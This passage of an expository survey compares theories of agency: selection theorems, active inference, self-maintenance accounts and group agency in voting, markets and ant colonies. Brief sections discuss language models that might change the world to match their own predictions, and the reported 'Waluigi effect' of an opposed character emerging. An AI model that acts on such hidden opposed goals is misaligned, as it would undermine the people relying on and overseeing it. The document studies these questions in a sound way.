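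Nayebi also gives the most direct answer to whether successful agents must share an internal structure. If two agents approach perfect performance on the same set of tests, and each stores only the distinctions those tests require, then their memories must be the same apart from labelling. He connects this to reports that artificial networks and animal brains develop similar representations when they perform similar tasks. The result depends on both conditions, but a pigeon and a trading firm do not face the same tests, and neither has an obvious reason to store only what it needs. Nayebi also says that different tasks select for different structures.

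### The lookup table

A machine could contain a list of every possible history of inputs, with the right action next to each one. It would behave exactly like an agent that plans, but it would do no planning and have no separate goal or world model. The researcher Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth includes this among the questions that selection theorems should answer, and Alex Altair has worked on stating it formally as the *agent structure problem*.

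The usual remedy is to limit the agent's size. If an agent can observe any of ten things at each step, a complete lookup table needs $10^{20}$ rows for the twentieth step alone. No brain or computer has room for that, but a short program could calculate the same actions as needed. A successful agent of limited size must therefore exploit regularities in its environment.

Ruling out the table does not prove that the agent plans, because it could be a collection of rules of thumb, each covering many situations. Selection may favour such rules because applying one is faster than planning, and an animal that reacts slowly is more likely to be eaten. There is also not always one correct way to divide a system into parts. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) observes that a limited agent must keep a finite summary of its history, and that all its other structure can be treated as part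 of one function that updates this summary. An engineer might describe the same agent as having a goal, a memory and a planner, or as having only a state and a rule for changing it.

The world-model theorems don't close this gap either. The environment in the experiment by Richens and colleagues has 20 states and five actions, which gives 2,000 possible transitions. A table covering 100 questions about each transition would need only 200,000 entries, and it could answer every question in the recovery procedure correctly. The researchers would recover an accurate world model from it, but the table would have no entry for a new kind of goal. They could work out the answer from the recovered model only by adding a planner of their own. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

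One way to look for a usable component is to change it and see what else changes. If a robot plans with a stored estimate of how often the door opens, changing that estimate should affect every plan that involves the door. If the robot instead looks up its answers in a table, changing one entry affects only one answer. Similarly, interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, alter a network's representation of a board game and check whether its moves change as if the board itself had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. The circularity is less of a problem for an experiment than for a proof, since a network without a usable model can fail the test.

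The distinction is easy to miss because researchers use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict both observations and actions. Two systems may each have a "world model" in one of these senses without sharing any parts.

### Broad optima

Most of these theorems describe agents that are perfect or within a set limit of perfect, but real selection processes do not simply pick the best design. Wentworth notes that a selection theorem could instead describe "broad" optima, designs that still work well after small changes. Evolution or training is more likely to find such designs and less likely to lose them.

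For example, suppose that one in ten of an organism's offspring carries a mutation. Design A leaves 100 offspring, but every mutation is fatal, so 90 survive. Design B leaves 95, but only one mutation in a hundred is fatal, so about 94.9 survive. Design B will take over the population, even though a theorem about the best possible design would predict A, because A does better without mutations.

Selection for robustness matters for the results that depend on an agent's memory holding nothing unnecessary, including Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem and Nayebi's theorem about matching memories. Such a memory is fragile, because every change to it destroys something the agent needs. Selection for robustness would favour duplicates and overlapping mechanisms, and two agents could then store the same information about their world in quite different arrangements.

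## Do theories of life and the brain extend to every agent?

While selection theorems start from competition between designs, the neuroscientist Karl Friston started from survival. A living thing can exist only within a narrow range of conditions, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees, and has to keep returning to them when its surroundings disturb it. According to his *free energy principle*, any system that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings will behave as if it were inferring what lies outside. The accompanying theory of behaviour, *active inference*, treats perceiving and acting as two ways of reducing a single quantity. These ideas are among the most ambitious candidates for a generic model because researchers have applied them to neurons, bacteria, plants and people.

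### Boundaries and beliefs

The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that the theory divides the world into four kinds of state. For a thermostat, the room's temperature is an external state, the sensor's reading is a sensory state, the heater switch is an active state, and whatever the device stores is an internal state. The sensory and active states are a Markov blanket if they carry all the information that the inside and outside share. Someone who knew the current reading and switch position could then learn nothing more about the room from the device's memory.

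According to the principle, the internal states encode beliefs about the external ones. These beliefs depend on a *generative model*, which consists of two sets of probabilities. $P(s)$ is the probability of each hidden state $s$ before any observation, and $P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observation $o$ in that state. Bayes' rule would turn these into exact beliefs, but the calculation is usually too large for a brain. The system instead holds an approximate belief $Q(s)$ and adjusts it to reduce the *variational free energy*:

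$$F = \underbrace{\sum_s Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}}_{\text{complexity}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_s Q(s) \ln P(o \mid s)}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from its starting point, and accuracy measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. A system with low free energy explains what it senses without changing its beliefs more than necessary. The complexity term has the same form as the penalty that information-theoretic bounded rationality places on departing from a default.

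The same quantity can also be written as

$$F = -\ln P(o) + \sum_s Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{P(s \mid o)}$$

The first term is the *surprise* of the observation, which is large when the generative model makes the observation improbable. The second is never negative and is zero only if $Q$ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Better beliefs can shrink only the second term, so reducing surprise requires a different observation.

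### A thermostat that expects warmth

Suppose a thermostat's generative model gives the room an 80% chance of being warm and a 20% chance of being cold. Its sensor is right 90% of the time, and it now reads low. The device could adopt any of these beliefs:

| Belief that the room is cold | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as before the reading | 0.00 | −1.86 | 1.86 |
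| 69%, the answer from Bayes' rule | 0.57 | −0.78 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 1.54 | −0.13 | 1.67 |

After a low reading, the belief given by Bayes' rule has the lowest free energy of any belief, 1.35, which equals the surprise of that reading. The thermostat can lower free energy further by turning on the heater. Once the room has warmed and the sensor reads high, free energy can fall to 0.30.

The 80% therefore stands for a preference, which active inference represents as an expectation that evidence does not revise. An unheated room in January may be warm one day in ten, and if the thermostat revised its expectation to match, the cold would stop being surprising and the heater would stay off. In an interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the researcher Jan Kulveit explains that the original literature calls such expectations "fixed priors". For example, evolution may have fixed the brain's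 expectation of a normal body temperature, so a person cannot get used to freezing. People then learn further expectations, such as wearing a jacket when it is 10 degrees outside, and these also act as goals.

*Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues, in which the agent plans by assuming that it achieved its goals and inferring which actions it most probably took. In Kulveit's example, someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds infers where their arm muscles are likely to be, and the arm moves there.

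The interviewer, Daniel Filan, wondered what stops such a person from looking at a picture of a cup instead. A thermostat could similarly satisfy its expectation by warming its own sensor. Whether it does depends on which observations its expectations cover and which actions it can take, so the modeller has to get both right. Kulveit adds that a system without fixed priors would by default only try to make its surroundings more predictable. The modeller has to add an agent's goals to the free energy formula, just as they would have to specify a utility function.

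### Testing a process model

The free-energy principle is hard to test because it is so flexible. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) cite a theorem that any system minimising a cost under uncertainty can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. Although Friston is one of them, they also accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data by construction. Finding a free energy description of a brain is therefore no evidence for the principle, just as finding a reward function that a stone maximises is no evidence that stones have goals.

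Some defenders compare the principle with Hamilton's principle in physics, which describes a system's path through time as one that makes a quantity called the action stationary. Physicists get a testable prediction from Hamilton's principle only after they specify the forces in a particular system. *Forced Friends* disputes the comparison. Even if the comparison holds, the predictions have to come from a *process model*, which specifies a generative model and how neurons or other parts carry out the inference.

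Isomura and colleagues tested one such model on cortical cells from rat embryos, grown on dishes with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the 32 stimulating electrodes followed source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse. Telling the sources apart was like picking out two voices at a noisy party. Over 100 sessions, some cells came to respond mainly to source 1 and others to source 2.

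The researchers modelled each culture as a simple network. They had already shown that the network's equations are equivalent to reducing free energy under a particular generative model. Under this equivalence, the cells' activity represents beliefs about which sources are on, their connection strengths represent beliefs about how the sources produce the pulses, and their firing thresholds represent the prior probability that a source is on.

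The researchers fitted the model to the first 10 sessions and used it to predict the other 90. Across 30 cultures, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in session 100. It also predicted the effects of drugs. Changing a simulated network's prior from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 disrupted its learning, and drugs that made the real cells more or less excitable disrupted learning in the cultures too.

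These are real predictions, since the later sessions could have gone differently. But the "observed" connection strengths were estimates, which the researchers obtained by fitting the same kind of network to later recordings. Because the equivalence works in both directions, anyone could also derive the same predictions from the network equations without mentioning beliefs. The results therefore support the network model but cannot show that its free energy interpretation is needed. The cells also could not change which pulses they received, so the experiment tested perception and learning but not action.

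*Predicting individual learning trajectories in zebrafish via the free-energy principle* describes a stronger test because the animals had to act. Zebrafish in a virtual-reality environment learned when to move and when to stay still based on what they saw. The researchers fitted the same type of network to recordings of each fish's brain activity, with different beliefs for each fish, and predicted long-term changes in its neural activity and its accuracy after training. One generic model therefore fits both the cultures and the fish. Both tests involved neurons, though, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would fit a firm.

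In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) emphasise using the framework to generate hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology. This role is more modest than being a theory of everything that persists, and the experiments fit it better.

### Does every boundary imply inference?

The most ambitious claim is that beliefs follow from a system's boundary. In 2013 Friston argued that if a system has a boundary called a Markov blanket and settles into a stable long-run pattern, its inside must appear to perform Bayesian inference about the outside. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several gaps in the argument.

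One problem is that papers define the blanket in different ways. Some define it causally, so that the inside and outside influence each other only through the sensory and active states. Others require the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the current sensory and active states. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other. For example, a thermostat that stores the average of its last ten readings can meet the causal condition but not the statistical one. The room affects it only through its sensor, but if a draught distorts the current reading, the stored average still carries extra information about the room. This is awkward for a theory of agents, because using memory to make up for poor current information is among the most useful things agents do.

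Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to the mathematical step that rewrites the system's motion as a reduction in free energy. With a further condition from later papers, the sensory states can no longer directly affect the internal states, and the active states can no longer directly affect the outside, so it is doubtful whether these states really are senses and actions.

Aguilera and colleagues examined how often the required conditions hold in very simple systems with linear equations, random noise and weak interactions. The conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and they required a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. The researchers think more complex systems are unlikely to meet the conditions more often, but they did not prove it.

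They also object that the principle describes an average over all the histories that lead to the same blanket state, whereas an individual's next move depends on its own history. They compare this to saying that a population's actions maximise evolutionary fitness on average, which, even if true, would be little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical problem in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They argue that writers on the free energy principle often treat Markov blankets as real boundaries of organisms, which the mathematics alone cannot justify. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s in his work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. The blanket in such a diagram depends on which variables the modeller includes.

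In 2021, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that Biehl and colleagues' observations concerned an early formulation. They also discussed which interactions across the blanket the theory allows, and distinguished exact from approximate inference. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel answered the other technical critique, by Aguilera and colleagues, in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022). They accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in the equations, but argue that the critique misinterprets how surprise relates to free energy. Newer papers claim only that the Bayesian interpretation holds on average, but Aguilera and colleagues think this leaves the problem of individual histories unsolved.

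In these replies, the principle's supporters defend a narrower version of the original. They have not shown that every persistent system with a boundary performs inference in a sense that helps predict its behaviour. But Biehl and colleagues point out that their critique does not affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy. The rat and zebrafish models can therefore succeed even if the general argument fails.

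### Language models as active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with the agents that active inference describes. The two match well in perception. Training adjusts a language model to reduce the difference between the text it predicts and the text it receives, as a brain supposedly does with sights and sounds. Active inference implies that a system with enough capacity can develop a rich model of the world from this objective alone, and the paper cites evidence that language models develop one.

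Kulveit and colleagues also use the comparison to explain why language models state falsehoods as facts. They describe someone whose only experience is overhearing conversations, and who switches every few minutes, without warning, to different speakers in a different year. If this listener heard that a woman had drawn her sword, they could not tell whether the speakers were discussing history, a novel or a video game. Fictional worlds would seem as real as the actual one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that giving models more stable context during training might help.

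Kulveit and colleagues regard language models and living agents as differing only in degree in their ability to act. Other researchers had argued that language models cannot act. A model's output can change the world when people publish it, carry out its plans or feed it into other software, but the models lack a fast loop from action back to perception. A person who moves a hand sees it move immediately. In 2023, developers trained a new model only about once a year, and little information about the previous model's effects reached the new one.

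Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways to close the gap, from slowest to fastest. Model outputs can end up in the next model's training text, developers can train on conversations with users, or a model can learn continuously from the results of its actions. They predict that a tighter feedback loop would make models more aware of themselves, just as someone watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. They also expect such models to begin changing the world to match the models' own predictions.

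Language models that run programs, read the results and try again now have a fast loop of action and feedback within a task. Kulveit and colleagues counted learning from the prompt and web search as minimal versions of this loop. It is less clear that the loop would produce a drive to make the world predictable. Ordinary training on text adjusts a model to fit that text and does not reward it for making the text easier to predict. Training with rewards can reinforce effects on the world, but the reward then determines which effects, much as fixed priors do in an animal. To predict what a particular language model will do, we would still need to know its equivalent of those priors.

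### Agents that maintain themselves

A different tradition also starts from life but draws a much smaller circle. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as a cell does by building its membrane.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not.
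- *Normativity.* The system can succeed or fail by standards that arise from its own organisation. Reaching sugar is a success for a bacterium because the sugar helps keep it alive.

A thermostat fails the first condition because it does not build or repair itself, and the last because a room at the wrong temperature is a problem for the occupants but not for the device. Abel and colleagues would reply that even the boundary depends on the observer's frame of reference.

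López-Díaz and Gershenson belong to the same broad tradition but want conditions that experimenters can test. They separate four properties that other writers often merge. *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the structures that hold it together while matter flows through it. *Goal-directedness* means that its activity tends to keep it viable. *Agency* requires a system to anticipate possible futures and use that anticipation to change how it interacts with its surroundings, so a system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent. *Open-endedness* means that a system can rebuild what it senses, what it can do and what its survival depends on.

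They treat Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools that can be useful once someone has shown that a system has this kind of organisation. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the kind of statistical description the free energy principle uses, so fitting it does not show that a system produces its own boundary or has anything at stake.

Their theory offers a provisional list of measurable signs. One is anticipatory adjustment. For example, if a bacterium's sugar usually runs out soon after the temperature drops, the cell might start saving energy while it still has sugar. An experimenter could break the link between the temperature drop and the loss of sugar, then see whether the response fades over time. Another sign is *semantic closure*, in which a system's symbols help build the machinery that interprets them, as genes do when they code for the proteins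 that read genes. A third is learning skills that the system corrects according to how they affect its survival. The list makes the theory more testable than a bare definition of life, but the theory remains a research programme until experimenters show that the signs occur together and predict something further about behaviour.

### Thermostats, firms and language models

These theorists mostly discuss organisms and machines, so the entries for firms below apply each account's conditions to a new case.

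| System | Free energy accounts | Self-maintenance accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | An agent in a minimal sense, if its states meet the statistical conditions | Not an agent, because people make it, repair it and set its goal |
| Firm | Possibly an agent, given a suitable boundary and generative model | Unclear, because it replaces its staff and earns the money it needs, but laws and contracts help define it |
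| Language model | An unusual agent with a slow or incomplete loop from action to learning | Not an agent so far, because it does not produce or maintain itself |

The wide boundary gives researchers one mathematical language for all three systems, but it also makes the theory less informative. For the thermostat, the free energy description predicts no more than the wiring diagram does. For the firm, nearly all the predictions would come from the generative model that someone wrote for it.

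The narrow boundary has the advantage that self-maintenance provides evidence of a system's goals besides its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal those goals. A biologist can study a bacterium's metabolism to find out what it needs, then predict that it will seek those things in places where nobody has observed it. A similar study of a thermostat could not reveal that it "wants" 20 degrees, because a person sets that temperature.

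But this boundary excludes systems whose behaviour we can best predict by assuming they have goals. A chess program has nothing at stake in a game, yet we can predict its moves well by taking the intentional stance. López-Díaz and Gershenson, however, include artificial systems in their programme and do not claim that every organism differs from every possible machine in where its goals come from.

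Survival also does not fully explain what living things do. Pacific salmon swim upstream to breed and then die, and honeybees die after stinging a mammal to defend the hive. A theorist can explain these cases by treating the family line or the colony as the system that maintains itself, but then needs a reason for choosing that system other than that it fits the behaviour. Similarly, the managers of a healthy company sometimes close it and return the money to its owners, which makes sense given the owners' goals but not as an attempt by the firm to survive.

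## Does one model fit both a group and its members?

If a firm or an ant colony is an agent, it is one made of other agents. A generic model should therefore predict when several agents form a larger one, and what the members' goals and beliefs imply about the group's. A group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent, as can happen in a vote among three people.

### Three partners and a vote

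Suppose three partners in a firm must choose between expanding (A), paying off debt (B) and paying themselves (C).

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each partner has a consistent ranking. But partners 1 and 3 prefer A to B, partners 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and partners 2 and 3 prefer C to A. By majority vote, the firm prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no utility function describes the firm's preferences. A broker who charged a fee for each change of plan could lead the firm from A to C, then to B, then back to A, with a majority approving every step.

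If all rankings are equally likely, three voters produce such a cycle over three options about 5.6% of the time, and very large groups do so about 8.8% of the time. With three options, cycles cannot occur if one of them, such as a compromise between two extremes, is nobody's last choice.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule removes the problem altogether. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that the group prefers X to Y whenever all its members do, and that its ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank those two. Then one member must be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

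Many real voting rules break the last condition. For example, three members of a committee prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. They give 1 point to a first choice and 0 to a second, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Then someone proposes D, which every member likes less than B. The first three members rank the options A, B, D, and the other two rank them B, D, A. With 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, B wins by 7 points to 6. Adding D has produced a decoy effect in the committee, although no member has changed their preference between A and B.

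Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If members can also report how strongly they prefer each option, on a common scale, the group can add up their utilities and maximise the sum. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. But someone has to choose the weights. The members' choices do not reveal them, because doubling all of one member's utilities would not change what that member chooses when acting alone.

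### Two shoppers and one bag

Markets have no voting rule, but adding up purchases causes a similar problem. Suppose two shoppers each have 10 tokens to spend a day. On Monday, an apple costs 1 token and a grape costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| | Monday (apples, grapes) | Tuesday (apples, grapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper 1 | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| Shopper 2 | (0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Together | (4, 8) | (8, 4) |

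Both shoppers pass GARP. Shopper 1 could not have afforded Monday's fruit on Tuesday, when it would have cost 11 tokens, and shopper 2 could not have afforded Tuesday's fruit on Monday. But the pair fails, because on each day it spent 20 tokens when it could have bought the other day's combination for 16. An economist who saw only the combined purchases would conclude that the household's choices are inconsistent and give it a CCEI of 0.8.

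In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu studied excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own. They proved that, leaving aside prices close to zero, almost any continuous relation between prices and total excess demand can come from some collection of ordinary utility maximisers. Only two general restrictions remain: doubling every price leaves excess demand unchanged, and the goods people want to acquire are worth as much as the goods they want to give up.

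These theorems only establish what is possible. Each shopper above buys more of a fruit when its price goes up, which real shoppers rarely do. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that a market can also be more orderly than its members. If many shoppers choose at random among the combinations of fruit that use up their money exactly, they spend half of it on each fruit on average, so their average purchases of a fruit fall when its price rises. Like the rat that pressed both levers equally often, the crowd behaves as if it maximised utility, although none of its members maximises anything.

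### Ants that choose better together

A colony of house-hunting ants can be more consistent than its members. *Temnothorax* colonies often have to move because they live in fragile places such as hollow acorns, and they prefer nests with small entrances and dark interiors. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies split roughly equally between two nests. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled one of the two but was even brighter inside, and these did not affect the colonies' choices.

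Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and whole colonies the same choice between two nests. The isolated ants' preference changed depending on which decoy they had experienced, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same.

The proposed explanation is that most scouts in a colony know only one nest, so they cannot compare it with a decoy. An isolated ant has to visit several nests herself, and her judgement of one can then affect her judgement of another. A colony chooses a nest through recruitment. A scout that finds a suitable nest leads a nestmate there, and the recruit inspects it for herself. Scouts recruit faster to better nests, so those nests fill up sooner. According to *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, once enough ants are inside, the scouts switch to carrying the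 rest of the colony and its brood.

An ant colony can choose well between nests without any ant comparing them. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model that reproduces the colonies' behaviour, in which each ant only accepts or rejects the nest in front of her. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, add that the ants' standards should vary. Suppose 100 ants have standards spread evenly from 0 to 10. About 70 will accept a nest of quality 7, and about 50 will accept a nest of quality 5. Adding a decoy of quality 4, which about 40 will accept, doesn't change those numbers.

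Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because each ant judges a single nest instead of ranking several. The ants also want the same thing and differ only in how demanding they are. If the three partners in the firm each approved their top two plans, every plan would get two votes. The firm's preferences would no longer be cyclic, but it would still not have chosen a plan.

*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) tested this explanation by timing the ants. It compared two models that Kacelnik and other researchers had developed for vertebrates. In the "tug of war" model, the options compete directly until one is far enough ahead, so choosing between two options takes longer than accepting one. In the "sequential choice" model, the options race and the first to reach a threshold wins, so having two options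 makes the decision faster. For example, if each of two similar nests is equally likely to take 60 or 120 minutes to be accepted, one nest alone takes 90 minutes on average, but the quicker of the two takes 75.

Single ants took longer when they had two nests to choose from, while colonies took less time. Both differences were narrowly significant (p = 0.04 for each). Neither model fitted perfectly. For example, colonies that ended up in the better nest were no faster than colonies that had no alternative. Still, the race model, which came from research on birds, fits a colony better than it fits the colony's own members. A generic model can therefore apply at both levels, in that researchers can test it on each, but the version that fits the group may not fit its members.

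Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that single ants chose better than colonies when one nest was clearly superior. Colonies do better when there are many nests to choose from. According to Science News, isolated ants given four good and four poor nests chose a good one only half the time, which is no better than chance. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two nests, but the group still found a good home.

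A colony's preferences can also change. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports an experiment in which 10 of 26 colonies at first preferred a nest with a small entrance to one with a dark interior. After choosing between nests that differed only in their entrances, 17 preferred the one with the small entrance. A model with one fixed utility function per colony would not capture this change. Sasaki and colleagues also caution that ants rarely choose a home alone, so an isolated ant's mistakes may be weak evidence of how well evolution has equipped her for her normal work.

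### When does a group count as an agent?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that any agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on its representations to bring about what it wants. An ant colony plausibly meets these conditions. The number of ants in a possible new nest tracks the nest's quality, and the colony moves there when that number is high enough.

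List and Pettit also expect a group agent's attitudes to be reasonably consistent, but majority voting can make them inconsistent even when the members aren't ranking options. Suppose a firm will launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| Director | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

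Each director's views are consistent, but the board holds that the product is safe and profitable and that it should not launch. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule.

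List and Pettit recommend giving up the last requirement. For example, the board could vote only on safety and profitability and draw its conclusion from the results. It would then launch a product that two of the three directors would not launch. The group's view on launching would no longer summarize its members' views on launching, although it would still depend on their views on safety and profitability. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right. Polling the directors on the launch would give the wrong prediction, but someone who knew the board's procedure and the directors' views on safety and profitability would predict the decision correctly.

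### A committee with vetoes

A group can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth considers a committee that accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off and at least one better off. Suppose a firm's sales and safety departments each score designs out of 10, and the current design gets 5 from both. Safety would veto a new design that gets 7 from sales and 4 from safety. If the firm already had the new design, sales would veto going back. Like the jobs in Rome and Paris, the two designs are unranked rather than tied.

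This firm's behaviour depends on where it starts, so no utility function over designs explains it. But nobody can use it as a money pump if both departments care about money. No accepted change makes either department worse off, so a series of changes can never end with the original design and less cash. If the three partners had vetoes, the broker couldn't exploit them either, because every change of plan would hurt one of them. Wentworth suggests that markets and perhaps human minds work like such committees, in which case incomplete preferences would be a normal product of selection rather than a defect.

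Wentworth and David Lorell later argued against this conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose the firm will be offered either a design that scores 7 for sales and 4 for safety or one that scores 4 for sales and 7 for safety, with equal probability. If each department has a veto, the firm will keep its current design, which scores 5 for both. If the departments agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected score of 5.5. A firm that keeps this agreement acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two scores, and its preferences over these designs become complete. But once the offer arrives, one department will wish it still had a veto, so the argument depends on whether members can make binding agreements. Departments can sometimes do this with contracts and managers. It is less clear what would enforce an agreement between competing drives in one animal.

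### Theories meant for every level

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of agents. He compares the situation with strategy before game theory, when generals, gamblers and board-game players understood parts of the subject but had no common mathematics. His test for a "superagent" is whether the intentional stance helps to predict both the whole and its parts. A corporation passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't. He admits that he can't satisfactorily explain why they differ.

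Kulveit sets out three requirements for a formal theory, which the essay does not itself provide. First, the whole and its parts should be the same type of mathematical object, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" would not qualify. Second, the theory should describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a superagent that gains agency by reducing its members' agency. Third, its objects should represent something like beliefs and goals. He thinks that Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, a formal account of an agent's options, represent actions better than goals. He is drawn to active inference because it expresses everything as beliefs.

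A reviewer of the essay offered a simple model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Tossing a coin can be the uniquely best choice for one player, if that player believes the other will somehow exploit any definite choice. But for the pair, two coin tosses produce only an average of the definite outcomes, which can never be uniquely best. Each player can therefore have an intention when the pair has none. The model is limited, because two strangers who both happened to choose heads would count as having a collective intention. McGregor and colleagues found the same weakness in behavioural tests of single agents. The reviewer also thinks theorists should develop the theory of single agents first.

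Richard Ngo set out a related programme in *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025). He looks for a theory between expected utility theory and active inference, in which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents that bargain under rules that encourage honesty. This was also a sketch, but Lee, Kondor and Ngo have since formalised one part of the general idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

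They represent an agent as a set of probabilities $P_i(o)$ for the possible outcomes. As in active inference, these stand for both what the agent expects and what it favours, and the agent's utility for an outcome is $\ln P_i(o)$. Adding up the members' utilities with weights $\beta_i$ and converting the total back into probabilities gives the group:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

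The weights sum to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The alternative is to take a weighted average of the members' probabilities, which amounts to drawing lots for who decides. With equal weights, the two rules treat a pair of departments very differently:

| Outcome | Sales | Safety | Group by multiplying | Group by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 80% | 80% | 96.6% | 80% |
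| Sales's own plan | 19.9% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Safety's own plan | 0.1% | 19.9% | 1.7% | 10% |

Each department's expected utility, by its own measure, is −0.51 alone, −0.36 in the group that multiplies and −1.03 in the group that averages. Multiplying works almost like a veto, because a plan that one member nearly rules out becomes rare for the group.

Lee and colleagues prove that all members can gain in this way only if there are at least three outcomes, and that they can never all gain by averaging. The first limit holds because, with two outcomes, the group's probability for the first lies between those of its members. For both to gain, the member with the higher probability would have to favour the second outcome while the member with the lower probability favoured the first, which is impossible.

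This theory meets Kulveit's first requirement because it describes both members and groups as sets of probabilities. Replacing a department with employees whose combined probabilities match the department's leaves the firm's probabilities unchanged. The theory can also represent conflict between levels. For example, a department may gain from joining the firm while one of its employees loses, and some agents cannot form a group that benefits them all, whatever weight each one has.

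But it leaves out much of what groups do. It covers a single moment and a finite list of outcomes, and it takes the weights as given, so it does not yet include the bargaining that Ngo had in mind. A member could gain influence by exaggerating, since reporting a tiny probability for a plan comes close to vetoing it. The same numbers also represent both expectations and wishes, which is awkward for a fire insurer, who expects fires without wanting them. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be divided into any number of different subagents. A network's output probabilities therefore cannot determine which subagents it contains, if any, just as behaviour alone could not determine an agent's planner and reward function.

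Their application to language models needs the same caution. Some users have reported a "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful makes the opposite character easier to elicit. Lee and colleagues prove that, for small changes, strengthening a benevolent component enough while keeping overall behaviour almost the same requires either strengthening an opposed component or weakening other benevolent ones. They do not claim to have found such components in any trained network.

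### What a model of a group has to contain

An observer can treat a firm or colony as one agent as long as its members and their connections stay the same, because a model fitted to the group's past behaviour already reflects how the members combine. The model becomes unreliable when the membership or the way members combine changes. To predict the group's behaviour after such a change, the model needs at least one rule for combining the members' goals and another for combining their information.

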